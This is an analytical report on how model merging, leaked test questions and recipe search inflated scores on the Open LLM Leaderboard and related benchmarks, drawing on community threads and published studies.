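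In a broader comparison of 110 automatic merges, those that scored higher on TruthfulQA tended to score lower on the other benchmarks. If a trait raised a model's leaderboard average at the expense of other abilities, models could get worse as they climbed the leaderboard.

A January 2024 table of scores by CultriX-Github (2024) shows how much one benchmark can affect a ranking. The table averages scores on AGIEval, TruthfulQA, BigBench and a group of tests called GPT4All. SevereNeuralBeagleTrix-7B averages 2.2 points higher than Marcoro14-7B-slerp. Nearly two thirds of that lead comes from TruthfulQA, where it scores 5.4 points higher, while on AGIEval it scores 0.3 points lower. Choosing models by their average score mostly selects for performance on a single benchmark when the candidates differ much more on that benchmark than on the others.

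The pattern in the 110 merges has several possible explanations, though. The merges drew on a small pool of related parents, so they are far from 110 independent observations, and a few ancestors could have produced the whole correlation. An ancestor trained on TruthfulQA questions would raise TruthfulQA scores without improving results on other benchmarks, and so would one that rarely agreed with anything. The correlation also can't show that merging was responsible, because the comparison doesn't include ordinary fine-tuned models.

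### Hiding merges, and finding them

In early 2024 Hugging Face removed merges from the leaderboard's default view, so visitors had to change a setting to see them. In a reply to gate369 in *Disconcerting Perception Surrounding Invisible "Merge" Due to Open LLM Leaderboard Defaults*, the company said its reasons stemmed from one problem, that almost nobody could establish what had gone into a merge. An ordinary fine-tuned model has two sets of training data to ask about. But the leaderboard by then contained merges of merges of models that their owners had since deleted, which made accidental contamination easy. Hugging Face had also observed that after a few rounds of merging and fine-tuning, models often had "academic results that do not translate well to actual use".

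The company added more practical reasons in the thread *Flagging models with incorrect tags*. It wanted to discourage people from flooding the rankings, and most visitors wanted a model to use or fine-tune, so they needed to know its data and licences.

People who made merges had reasonable objections. gate369, whose merges had ranked first several times, pointed out that the default settings grouped merges with flagged and deleted models, which made an ordinary technique look like misconduct. Another user wrote that merges now seemed like something to be ashamed of.

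The developer fblgit made a stronger argument in the discussion that rishiraj had started. fblgit wrote that a few leaked maths questions can't add two points on ARC, so the models must have improved. This is a fair objection to blaming leaked GSM8K questions for all the higher scores, but ARC scores could have been inflated in other ways. Labonne took a middle position, arguing that all models with suspect ancestors, including Labonne's own, should be flagged and hidden from the default view, but that the current merges also seemed to perform better than the uncontaminated models.

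The rule depended on honest tagging. Anyone who fine-tuned a merge was supposed to tag the result as a merge too, even if someone else had done the merging several steps earlier. Many developers didn't. A volunteer and Fourrier searched the rankings for untagged merges, and another user reported that filtering for pretrained models still produced a page full of merges. In *Please add merge tag*, ThiloteE complained to one developer whose merge was listed as "pretrained", a category for new base models.

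Enforcement also produced mistaken flags. The makers of SUS-Chat-34B protested that they had fine-tuned it directly from a base model, and a user reported that even Mistral AI's official Mixtral Instruct had been flagged. At first, mistaken flags could not be removed. The volunteer also noticed that some developers had stopped saying how they made their models, which made merges much harder to recognise.

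The new benchmarks did not solve this. In *merged models marked as non merged in the leaderboard*, fblgit reported a model on the second version that was identified as a merge in its own description but not in its leaderboard entry, and said the top 50 included more like it. Hugging Face offered to flag any examples that users reported. fblgit replied that the model was not contaminated and only needed the correct label.

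Because some merges are missing tags, a comparison of tagged merges with the remaining models on the leaderboard has merges in both groups. This makes the difference between merges and other models look smaller than it is.

### How large was the inflation?

The largest estimates of inflation come from users' impressions. In the discussion with gate369, a hobbyist called Phil337 wrote that Einstein v4, a fine-tuned version of Mistral 7B which averaged 66.7, performed about as well as merges that scored around 76. That would mean the merges' scores were inflated by more than nine points. Phil337 also thought that much larger models with lower scores, such as Mixtral 8x7B, were clearly better than any of these merges.

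Phil337 was not hostile to merging, and named a merge, Trinity v1, as a personal favourite. But the tests were informal, and Phil337 knew which model was which and what it had scored. Phil337 also made similar complaints in at least three of the discussions, so these complaints should not count as separate reports.

In yam-peleg, *Requested to temporary hide the models from the leaderboard*, a user gave a more detailed account of several days with Experiment26-7B, a sibling of one of YamshadowExperiment28-7B's parents. After being told that Cathy is faster than Jack and Jack is faster than Tom, the model could not work out whether Tom is faster than Cathy. When the user explained the reasoning, it swapped Jack and Tom and then gave no definite answer. It also denied well-documented facts about films and lectured the user about spreading rumours.

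The user suspected that this stubbornness was helping the model on TruthfulQA. A model that rejects most claims will reject the false ones too, which raises its score. This would be benchmark specialisation, and it wouldn't require leaked questions. The user doubted that there had been deliberate contamination and thought the model wrote better stories than any other version of Mistral 7B they had tried.

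In response to the complaints, Peleg asked Hugging Face to suspend the models' scores during an investigation. According to the thread yam-peleg, *Temporary removal of models for investigation*, the company agreed and asked for links to the relevant files. It later closed the request for inactivity, without a finding. Another user then asked whether the models were safe to merge, since people had already built new merges on them.

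The leaderboard changed its benchmarks in June 2024, which should have provided better evidence because many existing models were tested on questions that had not determined their earlier rank. The hosts of Latent Space noted that some models moved by up to 50 places, and thought the most likely reason was overfitting or contamination. Hugging Face found that some models with high GSM8K scores scored almost zero on the hardest MATH problems.

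Neither observation separates merges from other models, and there are other explanations for both. Competition problems are much harder than school maths, and Hugging Face suspected that some chat fine-tuning damages mathematical ability by making models too wordy. The company had also changed how it calculated the average. It rescaled each score so that random guessing earned zero:

$$s' = 100\cdot\frac{s-g}{100-g}$$

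where $s$ is the raw score and $g$ the score from guessing. With four options to choose from, $g$ is 25, so a raw score of 40 becomes 20. This alone can reorder models that haven't changed.

Changes to the scoring program can also shift a model's rank. According to TAIRC's *Benchmark Leaderboards Need Footnotes, Not Just Rankings*, Hugging Face found in February 2025 that it had been rejecting correct MATH answers because of their formatting. When it re-scored 3,751 submissions, some models moved more than 200 places. A shift of 50 places between two different sets of benchmarks is therefore poor evidence of overfitting. A fairer comparison would track merges and their parent models from one version of the leaderboard to the other. Someone could attempt this, since Hugging Face's *Open LLM Leaderboard Archive* still holds the first version's results.

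Controlled experiments exist for merging in general but apparently not for the leaderboard's own merges. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025) merged varying samples of up to 12 public fine-tuned versions of each of four base models, which had three to eight billion weights, and tested the results on 16 benchmarks. With task arithmetic, the chance of beating the base model and the size of the gain both rose steadily as more models were merged. TIES merges stayed close to the base model's performance. The largest gain on any single benchmark was 13%.

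The experiment sampled the models instead of searching for the best combination, so the trend can't be the result of picking a lucky winner. Merging can evidently raise benchmark scores without a search, which supports the people who said their merges were better. But beating the base model is easy for a merge of fine-tuned models, and the experiment does not rule out that some of those models had been trained on test questions.

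Even without a controlled test, we can estimate how much luck could have contributed. If a model has true accuracy $p_b$ on benchmark $b$, which has $n_b$ questions, the standard error of its average over six benchmarks is

$$\sigma_{\text{avg}} = \frac{1}{6}\sqrt{\sum_{b=1}^{6}\frac{p_b(1-p_b)}{n_b}}$$

The first version's test sets ranged from 817 questions to about 14,000. For a model averaging about 77%, the standard error is roughly 0.4 points. If all 7,400 models had been equally good and had made unrelated mistakes, the luckiest would have gained only about 1.6 points by chance, and shared mistakes would reduce that gain.

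Repeated merging might inflate scores more than this, because each round combines models that were already lucky on the same questions. Nobody has measured that effect on the leaderboard. But a merge recipe gives little control over individual answers, so luck is unlikely to explain a gap of nine points. If Phil337's impression was even roughly right, most of the gap must have come from specialisation or leaked questions.

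## How do leaked test questions pass from ancestor models into a merge?

Leaked questions affect a merge through the weights of its parents. When someone fine-tunes a model on data that includes test questions, training moves the weights towards the right answers. Merging software then carries part of that change into the new model, because it can't separate memorized answers from the parent's general skills. The person who runs the software may never have seen the questions.

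### What a merge keeps

Suppose parent B trained partly on test questions and parent A did not. As a simplification, split B's change from the base into $u$, which came from legitimate material, and $v$, which came from the leaked questions. Task arithmetic then gives

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_{\text{base}} + \lambda_A(\theta_A - \theta_{\text{base}}) + \lambda_B(u + v)$$

so the merge contains $\lambda_B v$. In an even average $\lambda_B$ is one half, and the merge keeps half of the change that the leak caused.

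A merge that keeps half of the change may not keep exactly half of the memorised answers. On a multiple-choice question, the model picks the option it rates highest, so a weakened memory is still enough to determine its answer on some questions but not on others.

Here is an illustration with made-up numbers. Both parents have a true accuracy of 60%. For every 100 benchmark questions, B has also memorised the answers to eight that it would otherwise get wrong, so it scores 68%. Let $\alpha$ be B's mixing coefficient, with the remainder going to A. Assume that blending improves real ability, most of all at an even mix, and that the share of memorised answers that survives is equal to $\alpha$. The benchmark score is then

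$$S(\alpha) = \underbrace{60 + 16\,\alpha(1-\alpha)}_{\text{true accuracy}} + \underbrace{8\,\alpha}_{\text{memorised}}$$

| B's coefficient | True accuracy | Memorised answers | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| 0.5 | 64 | 4 | 68 |
| 0.75 | 63 | 6 | 69 |
| 1 | 60 | 8 | 68 |

A recipe search on this benchmark would select 0.75. That merge scores 69%, but six of those points come from memorization, and the even blend is a slightly better model. A search on clean questions would select the even blend. That blend would still gain four points on the leaked benchmark from inherited contamination, so avoiding the benchmark during the search keeps the leak from affecting which merge is selected but doesn't remove the contamination.

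People on the Open LLM Leaderboard also chose high-scoring models as parents by hand. Their discussions from the winter of 2023–24 record several of the resulting family trees.

### TruthfulQA prompts in popular training data

UltraFeedback and Nectar are public collections of prompts, each with several answers ranked by quality. Developers use such data for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fine-tunes a model to make it more likely to produce the better-ranked answer. In *UltraFeedback contamination with TruthfulQA*, natolambert told Hugging Face that UltraFeedback included TruthfulQA prompts and that developers had used it to train Zephyr 7B beta. Hugging Face asked for a list of affected models and later closed the report for inactivity.

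Zephyr was also a parent in Goddard's mergekit-evolve tutorial. That search didn't use TruthfulQA, so the leak couldn't influence it, but the TruthfulQA score of any resulting merge would be suspect.

Users in *Potential data contamination with regards to ultrafeedback-binarized and Nectar datasets* also reported TruthfulQA prompts in Nectar and traced which models the prompts had reached. In one chain, LeoScorpius-7B-Chat-DPO was trained on Nectar and then became a parent of the merge trinity-v1. The model go-bruins-v2.1.1 was built on trinity-v1, and GreenNodeLM-v3olet-7B contained go-bruins. All four had been in the leaderboard's top 20, and the user who compiled the list included only models whose ancestry could be traced. Hugging Face tested the models, concluded that they were contaminated on at least TruthfulQA, and flagged them.

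The list initially included SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct and a model fine-tuned from it. Then somebody pointed out that SOLAR's developers had used a cleaned copy of UltraFeedback, without the TruthfulQA prompts. A suspicious dataset in a model's history is a good reason to test the model, but it doesn't prove that the model was trained on test questions.

Much of the spread was accidental. One developer had merged go-bruins with another model, learned that go-bruins had been flagged while the merge was waiting for evaluation, and asked how to withdraw it. MistralTrix-v1 apparently came from a merge of two models that Hugging Face had flagged, so its leak began at least two generations earlier.

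It is hard to say how much these prompts raised any model's score, because nobody in the discussion retrained a model without them for comparison. A user who liked go-bruins asked what percentage of the training data the prompts made up, but got no answer.

### From Marcoroni to NeuralBeagle14

The Marcoroni case involves a longer chain and weaker evidence. According to *The Unintended Consequences of Model Merging in the AI Landscape*, the lineage ran roughly as follows:

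1. Q-bert used una-cybertron-7b-v2, a model by fblgit, in a merge called MetaMath-Cybertron-Starling.
2. AIDC-ai-business applied DPO to that merge and released the result as Marcoroni-7B-v3.
3. Maxime Labonne, the developer of AutoMerger, used Marcoroni in the merge Marcoro14-7B-slerp.
4. The company Argilla fine-tuned Marcoro14.
5. Labonne merged Argilla's version into Beagle14-7B, and fine-tuned that to make NeuralBeagle14-7B.

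The evidence for a leak was circumstantial. Hugging Face had flagged version 3 of una-cybertron, which shared a dataset with the version 2 in this lineage. Users also suspected that Marcoroni had trained on GSM8K questions. In the Nectar discussion, Phil337 pointed out that Marcoroni scored five points higher on TruthfulQA than the model it was tuned from, and called that gain impossible. The gain is large, but preference training can change how readily a model rejects a false claim, so this doesn't prove that the questions leaked.

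Hugging Face never officially flagged Marcoroni-7B-v3 as contaminated. The model's owner deleted it, and Hugging Face said it usually doesn't flag deleted models because they no longer appear on the leaderboard. Marcoroni's contamination therefore remains a suspicion, although one user called Beagle14 and NeuralBeagle14 "definitely contaminated" because of it.

Labonne did not dispute this, writing "I'm embarrassed I inadvertently spread contaminated models" and describing an effort to rebuild the "merge pyramid" on healthier foundations, starting with a model called Darewin-7B. The response is creditable, but it isn't independent evidence, because Labonne relied on the same family tree as everyone else.

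By then Marcoroni had many other descendants. The user rishiraj had listed two merges of it with a chat model, another merge called mindy-7b, and two models named supermario.

### Turdus, a deliberate leak

The developer of Turdus, Daniel Devatman Hromada, who publishes as udkai, announced the contamination on the model's page. Hromada started from NeuralMarcoro14-7B, another of Labonne's models, and trained it with one pass of DPO on about 1,200 modified items from Winogrande, a benchmark of ambiguous pronouns. An earlier model, Garrulus, had received two passes.

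Hromada wanted to show that this training would raise scores on other benchmarks, and some of them did go up:

| Benchmark | NeuralMarcoro14-7B | Turdus | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 71.42 | 73.38 | +1.96 |
| HellaSwag | 87.59 | 88.56 | +0.97 |
| TruthfulQA | 65.64 | 67.11 | +1.47 |
| MMLU | 64.84 | 64.52 | −0.32 |
| GSM8K | 70.74 | 67.70 | −3.04 |
| Average of these five | 72.05 | 72.25 | +0.21 |

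Some of these changes are too large to be noise. If the two models disagree on 10% of questions, chance would typically move the difference between their scores by about 0.9 points on ARC and GSM8K and 0.3 points on HellaSwag, which has far more questions. The actual changes are more than three times that size on HellaSwag and GSM8K, and about twice that size on ARC. The changes on TruthfulQA and MMLU could easily be due to chance.

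Direct leakage would explain a high Winogrande score, but it can't explain the gain on ARC unless the training items overlapped with ARC questions, which Hromada doubted. The dataset link no longer works, so others can't easily check.

A second possibility is that the model learned a format. In *so whats the hypothesis?*, fblgit suggested that the training had reinforced the dry style these benchmarks share, and Hromada also wondered whether it exploited how the evaluation software scores answers. The pattern in the table fits this fairly well. For ARC, HellaSwag, TruthfulQA and Winogrande, the software compares the probabilities the model assigns to complete pieces of text. For MMLU, it compares only the probabilities of the option letters. Turdus got worse on GSM8K, where the model has to write out a solution.

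The gain on ARC could also be a real improvement. A commenter argued that Winogrande's questions target weaknesses in language understanding, and that models often fail easy ARC questions because they misread them. But better reading should also have helped with GSM8K's word problems, and the score on those fell by three points. The same commenter proposed a sensible control: training the same way on an equal number of new Winogrande-style questions. If ARC rose by as much, the leak would not be responsible. Nobody in the discussion reported trying this.

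Larger experiments have produced a similar effect. In *GAPERON*, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) deliberately continued training their French-English models on data that included benchmark test sets. Scores also rose on benchmarks they had left out of that last stage, while the quality of the models' writing fell moderately. The side effect of Turdus was therefore probably not a fluke. But in both cases something else got worse, which makes a general gain in ability unlikely. Learning the format of the tests seems the best explanation for most of the effect, so this report counts it as benchmark specialisation that accompanied a leak.

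People merged the models despite Hromada's openness. MichaelKarpe, in *[FLAG] Garrulus and Turdus based models*, listed merges that used one or the other, including NexoNimbus-7B, another merge made from it, and a series of successive merges from one account. At the time, every 7B model with a higher average than NeuralBeagle14 appeared to be contaminated. Hugging Face flagged the listed models, which left NeuralBeagle14, with its own suspect ancestor, near the top. Another user pointed out that Turdus's lineage was also under suspicion before Hromada added anything.

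### Does contamination add up?

Users often described contamination as something that builds up as people merge merges. One newcomer to the Nectar discussion asked whether the result would be "a cascading, ever increasing error". For plain averaging, the arithmetic suggests the opposite. If parent $i$ carries a change $v_i$ from leaked questions, the merge carries

$$\sum_i \alpha_i v_i, \qquad \sum_i \alpha_i = 1$$

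A merge keeps $v$ at full strength if all the parents share it, and keeps the fraction $\alpha_i$ of it if only parent $i$ has it. After $k$ rounds of even merging with clean partners, $v/2^k$ is left. Marcoroni's change passed through two merges before reaching NeuralBeagle14, so about a quarter of it remained if both were even blends and the other parents were clean. The average never contains more of $v$ than the most contaminated parent did.

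Zaman, Choshen and Srivastava (2023), in *Fuse to Forget*, tested this with GPT-2, a small early language model. They fine-tuned three copies on 3,000 news articles each, 1,000 of which were shared by all three, until the models memorised the text. Then they averaged the weights. They measured memorisation by comparing the probabilities that the original GPT-2 and the fine-tuned model gave to an article. A score of 1 matches the original GPT-2, and lower scores mean more memorisation.

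| Model | Articles only one model saw | Articles all three saw |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model, on its own articles | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Average of the three | about 0.66 | 0.24 |
| One model trained on everything | 0.32 | 0.32 |

Averaging the models erased much of what only one of them had memorised, but almost nothing that all three had memorised. Adding more models strengthened both effects. In another experiment, Zaman and colleagues trained six copies of BERT, an older text-classification model, each with a different shortcut for guessing labels. The averaged model retained almost none of the shortcuts and did slightly better at the actual task.

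The experiments of Horoi, Wolf and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Parameter Interference*, point the same way and help to explain it. They define how strongly a model has memorised a training example $x$ as the difference it makes to have trained on it:

$$\text{mem}(x) = \mathbb{E}[c(x) \mid x \in S] - \mathbb{E}[c(x) \mid x \notin S]$$

where $c(x)$ is the model's confidence in the right answer and $S$ is its training set. They estimated this for image classifiers by training 40 models per dataset with different examples left out. Easy examples scored almost zero, because a model learns to classify them without having seen them. For the hardest examples the score rose from 0.21 after 256 training steps to 0.45 after 2,048.

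The later steps improved the individual models but made their merges worse. With seven language tasks, average accuracy before merging rose from 78.2% to 81.9% between those two points, while most merging methods lost at least 2.4 percentage points. The hardest 30% of examples accounted for over half of those that a merge got wrong after its parent had got them right.

This matters for leaked test questions because a leak raises the score only on questions the model would otherwise get wrong, and most of those are hard. Merging should therefore remove the benefit of a leak faster than it removes ordinary skill. This is an inference, because Horoi and colleagues studied training examples and merged models trained on different tasks, whereas the leaderboard's merges combined models with similar training.

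Merging can also preserve or strengthen a leak. With task arithmetic, merging two parents that have the same leak, each with a coefficient of 1, doubles the original weight change. With TIES, a large change that only one parent has can pass through at full strength. Merging four parents that each have a strong trace of a different benchmark can also leave weak traces of all four. Nobody seems to have measured any of these effects with leaked test questions.

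The experiments also left out two things that happened on the leaderboard. People chose parents by score, so the parents in each new merge were likely to carry the same leak, and merging doesn't dilute a leak they share. Some developers also fine-tuned on contaminated data again between merges, as Phil337 complained. The users were right that contamination persisted and spread through the rankings, but repeated selection and retraining can explain that even if merging itself doesn't strengthen a leak.

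### Leaks in the base model

If test questions leaked into the base model's training data, every parent fine-tuned from that model inherits the leak, so merging the parents can't dilute it.

Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024), in *ConStat*, provide some evidence that this happened with Mistral 7B. They gave about 20 reference models both an original benchmark and a comparison test, and fitted a curve $H$ that predicts a model's score on the original from its score on the comparison. The excess is

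$$\delta = S_{\text{original}} - H(S_{\text{comparison}})$$

The curve accounts for difficulty, so a harder comparison test doesn't by itself produce an excess. When the researchers deliberately contaminated 61 models, the estimates closely matched the true inflation.

They then examined the three highest-ranked 7B models on the Open LLM Leaderboard in May 2024. One was Experiment26-7B, the model that couldn't work out whether Tom was faster than Cathy. Its excess, in percentage points, depended heavily on the comparison:

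| Benchmark | Same questions, reworded | New questions, same style | Different test of the skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 2.1 | 7.6 | 29.7 |
| ARC | −3.8 | −0.5 | 22.4 |
| HellaSwag | 1.4 | −3.3 | 13.1 |
| MMLU | −1.4 | 1.4 | not tested |

The other two models gave nearly the same results. Their raw scores were within 0.15 points of Experiment26-7B's on all four benchmarks, so they are probably close relatives and add little independent evidence.

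The alarming figures in the last column need careful interpretation, because the comparison for GSM8K was a multiple-choice test that leaves a model no room to write out its reasoning, and several respectable small models showed an excess of 30 points or more on it. The 7.6-point gap on new GSM8K-style questions is stronger evidence. Luck would typically shift a score on GSM8K's 1,319 questions by only about 1.2 points. The model still did well when the researchers reworded the questions, so it had not simply memorised the wording. Models that Dekoninck and colleagues had deliberately trained on reworded test questions also did well on reworded questions but worse on new ones.

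They suggest that selection among thousands of entries could have caused the excess, and that merging with settings tuned on benchmarks could have made it worse. But their results also show an excess of 8.3 points on the same test for the original Mistral 7B, which is not a merge, so its descendants could have inherited the problem.

Mistral AI's own instruction-following versions of the model, however, showed almost no excess, or a negative one. Fine-tuning can apparently erase the effect, so Experiment26-7B may have acquired its excess from later training rather than inherited it. The two possibilities are hard to separate without Experiment26-7B's full history.

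Leaks are easier to see in newer base models. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) counts a test question as leaked only if a model's output reproduces it in full, including the reference answer. By this rule, DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base leaked 9.1% of HumanEval, or 15 of its 164 programming tasks, and Hy3-preview-Base leaked 6.7%. After solving one HumanEval task, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out the next ones in order. Models fine-tuned from one of these bases inherit the leaked material, so a merge of them starts with it in every parent.

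Test questions can leak into training data by accident. Godey and colleagues found that the automatic filters developers use to pick high-quality web pages tend to rate leaked benchmark questions very highly. Stricter filtering can then increase the share of test questions in the training data.

### When the ranking survives

If every model has the same leak, their scores rise together and their ranking stays the same. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, argue that this is what usually happens. They reanalysed the answers of 47 public models to 3,691 questions from ARC, GSM8K, HellaSwag and MMLU, and ranked the models once on the original wording and once on a paraphrase of each question. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.997, where 1 means an identical order, and no model moved by more than three places.

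When Xiao and Cheng added versions of Llama 2 deliberately trained on the GSM8K test set, one fell 17 places on the paraphrased questions and another fell 10. A version trained on the test set only once fell four places, and a control trained only on GSM8K's legitimate training questions did not fall. The method can therefore detect a strong leak, and it found few among the public models, where only three of 188 combinations of model and benchmark stood out on both paraphrased and newly written questions.

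Xiao and Cheng name about ten model families, such as Llama, Qwen and Mistral, all of which are developers' own releases, not merges. Xiao and Cheng took their data from Dekoninck and colleagues, who had also tested the three leaderboard models, so the 47 models in the study may include those three. The study therefore covers at most a handful of models from the merging community.

Its conclusion also may not carry over to the top merges on the leaderboard, which were often within a point of each other. The 47 models range from about 4% to 90% on GSM8K, so a few points of inflation can't change their order much. Paraphrasing would also have missed the excess in Experiment26-7B, which appeared only with new questions. Xiao and Cheng note a similar problem, in which a model that had trained on paraphrased test questions rose by three places. With newly written questions as the reference, the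 overall correlation was still 0.972, but for HellaSwag alone it was 0.862.

For merges, the result suggests only that the ranking among models that share a contaminated ancestor may be roughly right, even though all their scores are too high. Comparisons between those merges and a clean model from outside the family are unreliable, and developers of ordinary fine-tuned models were complaining about these comparisons.

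### Near-duplicates of test questions

A model can also benefit from questions that only resemble the test. In *Soft Contamination and Local Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the published training data of Olmo 3, an open model, for semantic duplicates, text with the same content as a test question in different words or code. Ordinary filters miss these because they look for matching strings of words. They examined all of the fine-tuning data but only 1% of the pretraining data, and still found at least one duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a set of small Python exercises, and for 76% of a set of competition problems from CodeForces.

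They then fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of half of a benchmark and tested it on both halves. The commenter had proposed a similar control experiment for Turdus, with different benchmarks. On MuSR, the long reasoning puzzles from the leaderboard's second version, accuracy rose from 66% to about 86% on the half with duplicates and by just as much on the other half. Accuracy hardly changed on True Detective, another benchmark of mystery puzzles.

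Results on other benchmarks were less clear. Duplicates of MBPP problems raised scores on the unseen half by about seven points, and scores on HumanEval, a separate programming test, by nearly 12. Reworded duplicates of logic-grid puzzles barely helped, and one heavily altered version made the model worse.

The effect appears even when only a small share of the training data is contaminated. In a more realistic test, the researchers replaced 5% of a clean set of 10,000 training examples with near-duplicates of MuSR questions. Olmo 3 then scored higher than the same model trained on clean data, by 16.9 points on the questions that had duplicates and 11.4 points on those that did not. Two Qwen models showed similar gains. For Olmo 3, training on exact copies of the questions did not improve its score on the unseen half.

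No published experiment seems to have merged models with this kind of contamination, but there is reason to expect it to survive merging better than memorised answers do. Averaging mostly destroys what only one parent has learned, and the duplicates of MBPP problems were in every stage of Olmo 3's training data, including the base model's, so parents built on that base would share the exposure. The model also learns from them a general way of handling one type of question, which several parents could easily share. Because the gain extends to questions with no duplicate in the training data, holding out half of a benchmark would not reveal it.

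## How do searched merges score on questions the search never saw?

Searched merges usually beat their parents on new questions, but by a smaller margin than on the questions used in the search. In *EvoGM* (Jiang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), searched merges lost about a third of their advantage over unsearched ones when tested on new questions from the same benchmark. Much of the remaining advantage was specific to that benchmark, since the same software gained little over merging without a search when it had to find one merge for eight benchmarks at once.

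The best-known study of recipe search, by Sakana AI, reports only final test scores. Readers therefore cannot calculate its generalisation gap, which is the score on the search set minus the score on a held-out set.

### Sakana AI's Japanese maths models

Akiba and colleagues wanted a model that could solve maths problems in Japanese, so they merged three parent models fine-tuned from Mistral 7B: Shisa Gamma, which is good at Japanese, and WizardMath and Abel, which are good at maths in English. The final test was the Japanese part of MGSM, a set of translations of the first 250 questions in GSM8K's test split.

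For the search set, Akiba and colleagues translated the other 1,069 questions of the same test split. They had a good reason to use test questions, although this resembles the practice that mergekit's developers had asked users to avoid. The maths models' developers had trained them on GSM8K's training split, so a merge could score well on those questions by keeping its parents' memorised answers. Akiba and colleagues tried the training split in early experiments and found that they couldn't evaluate merges accurately with it.

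Their weight search used DARE with TIES and adjusted only six numbers, two for each parent. The researchers used CMA-ES to try 1,000 recipes in generations of nine, and kept the one with the most correct answers on the search set. They also tried giving groups of layers their own settings but saw no notable improvement, which they attributed to having too few questions.

The layer search had far more values to tune. With the layers of its two models repeated three times, there were 192 on-off switches, plus scaling factors for jumps from one layer to another. The search ran for 100 generations of 128 candidates. The researchers also combined the two methods by using the finished weight merge as one of the two models in a layer search.

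An answer counted as correct only if the final number was right and the reasoning was in Japanese. The paper also reports MGSM scores from a standard Japanese test program that uses different prompts:

| Model | Score in the search's format | Correct out of 250 | Score with other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shisa Gamma | 9.6 | 24 | 29.6 |
| WizardMath | 18.4 | 46 | 38.8 |
| Abel | 30.0 | 75 | 28.0 |
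| Unsearched DARE-TIES merge | 35.2 | 88 | not reported |
| Layer merge | 36.4 | 91 | 30.0 |
| Weight merge | 52.0 | 130 | 50.0 |
| Combination | 55.2 | 138 | 40.0 |

The weight merge answered 42 more questions correctly than the unsearched merge of the same parents, which is too large a gap to be luck. Even if the two disagreed on 40% of the questions, chance would typically move the difference by only about 10 questions. A second weight search, with a different maths model in place of WizardMath, reached 52.4%. However, the unsearched merge is a fairly weak baseline, because its settings came from a popular tutorial and nobody had tuned them for this task.

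The other differences are much less certain. The layer merge beat the unsearched weight merge by three questions. The combination beat the weight merge by eight questions. That lead is about 1.6 standard errors if the two disagree on 10% of the questions, and less if they disagree more often.

With the other prompts, the combination fell ten points behind the weight merge. WizardMath's score more than doubled, and the weight merge's lead over the best parent shrank from 22 points to 11. Part of the original lead probably came from answering in the required form, which WizardMath could also do with better prompts. The researchers wanted a model that explains its answers in Japanese, so that part of the lead was useful, but it doesn't reflect better mathematical ability.

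The combination did relatively worse on other tests too. On the eight non-maths tasks in the Japanese test program, the weight merge averaged 73.1, Shisa Gamma 70.6 and the combination 69.5. In a separate experiment with models that answer questions about images, the combination led the weight merge 20.4 to 19.7 on questions like those in the search set, but trailed 47.6 to 51.2 on a new set of 50 questions about Japanese scenes. This looks like benchmark specialisation, and a search with so many adjustable parts has more ways to specialise. But the pattern didn't hold with larger parents of 13 billion weights, where the combination beat the weight merge on MGSM under both sets of prompts.

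The combination's score may also be inflated by selection on the final test itself. Akiba and colleagues tried all possible pairs and orders of models in the layer search and reported the best. They describe the test set as "strictly isolated from the optimization process", but don't say whether they used validation or test results to choose the best order. If they used test results, the best of 12 equally good merges that disagree on 10% of questions would gain about 2.3 points by luck, which is most of the combination's 3.2-point lead. The gain would be smaller if some orders were plainly bad, and in the 13-billion-weight experiment, reversing the order lowered the score from 23.2 to 12.8.

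Neither the paper nor its appendix gives any merge's score on the search questions. With 1,000 fixed recipes and 1,069 questions, the best-scoring merge's search score could exceed its true accuracy by up to about 7 points under the union bound. If the merges were equally good and disagreed on 10% of answers, the expected gap would be only about 2 points.

The missing scores would also help explain another of the paper's results. When the researchers added eight irrelevant models, such as ones for German and biomedicine, to the parents, the merge's test score fell from 50.0 to 40.8. A low search score would mean the search had failed to find a good recipe among so many settings, while a high one would mean it had overfitted.

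### Why these merges need a new maths test

The search used translated versions of 1,069 of the 1,319 questions in GSM8K's test split to choose the recipe, and the other 250 served as the final test. A later score for one of these merges on the English GSM8K test therefore isn't a held-out score, because 81% of the questions had already influenced, in translation, which merge was chosen.

The search probably inflated the weight merge's score only slightly, because it adjusted just six numbers, whereas training on test questions can adjust billions of weights. If we round each of the six to one of ten values, there are a million possible recipes, and the union bound limits the inflation to about 9 points in 95% of cases, though the actual inflation is likely much lower.

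The translated questions may do more harm as a public dataset. Akiba and colleagues published them so that others could repeat the search, but anyone who fine-tunes a model on them is training on GSM8K's test split in Japanese. For comparison, the researchers fine-tuned each parent on the 1,069 questions themselves. The best of these models scored 43.2% on MGSM, compared with 52.0% for the weight merge. With so few questions, choosing six numbers for the merge worked better than fine-tuning the weights directly.

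The 250 MGSM questions may not be strictly held out either. All the parents descend from Mistral 7B, and Dekoninck and colleagues found signs that its GSM8K score was inflated. But inherited contamination would also help the parents and the unsearched merge, so it can't easily explain why the searched merge did so much better.

### How much of the gain carries over

Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned ten copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, on different kinds of training data. For each of eight benchmarks, they drew 200 questions for the search (70 for MMLU-Pro) and up to 1,000 for the final test. They searched separately for each benchmark with each of four methods. One was CMA-ES, and two others move a swarm of candidate recipes towards the best ones found so far. The fourth was their own method, EvoGM, which trains small neural networks on earlier trials to turn weak recipes into stronger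 ones.

These are averages over the eight benchmarks, calculated from their results, with each gap worked out before rounding:

| Models | Search set | Test set | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 37.8 | 32.7 | 5.2 |
| Four unsearched merges | 37.9 | 33.8 | 4.1 |
| Best parent for each benchmark | 43.6 | 37.3 | 6.3 |
| Four searched merges | 46.6 | 39.5 | 7.2 |

The base model scored 5.2 points lower on the test set than on the search questions, even though nobody selected it for its score. Chance would typically account for about 1.4 points, so the search questions were probably easier. The searched merges fell by about 3 points more than the unsearched ones and 2 points more than the base model, so the search probably inflated their scores by 2 to 3 points.

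The searched merges led the unsearched ones by 8.8 points on the search set and 5.7 on the test set. About a third of the search-set lead therefore came from selecting merges by their scores on those questions, and the rest carried over to new questions.

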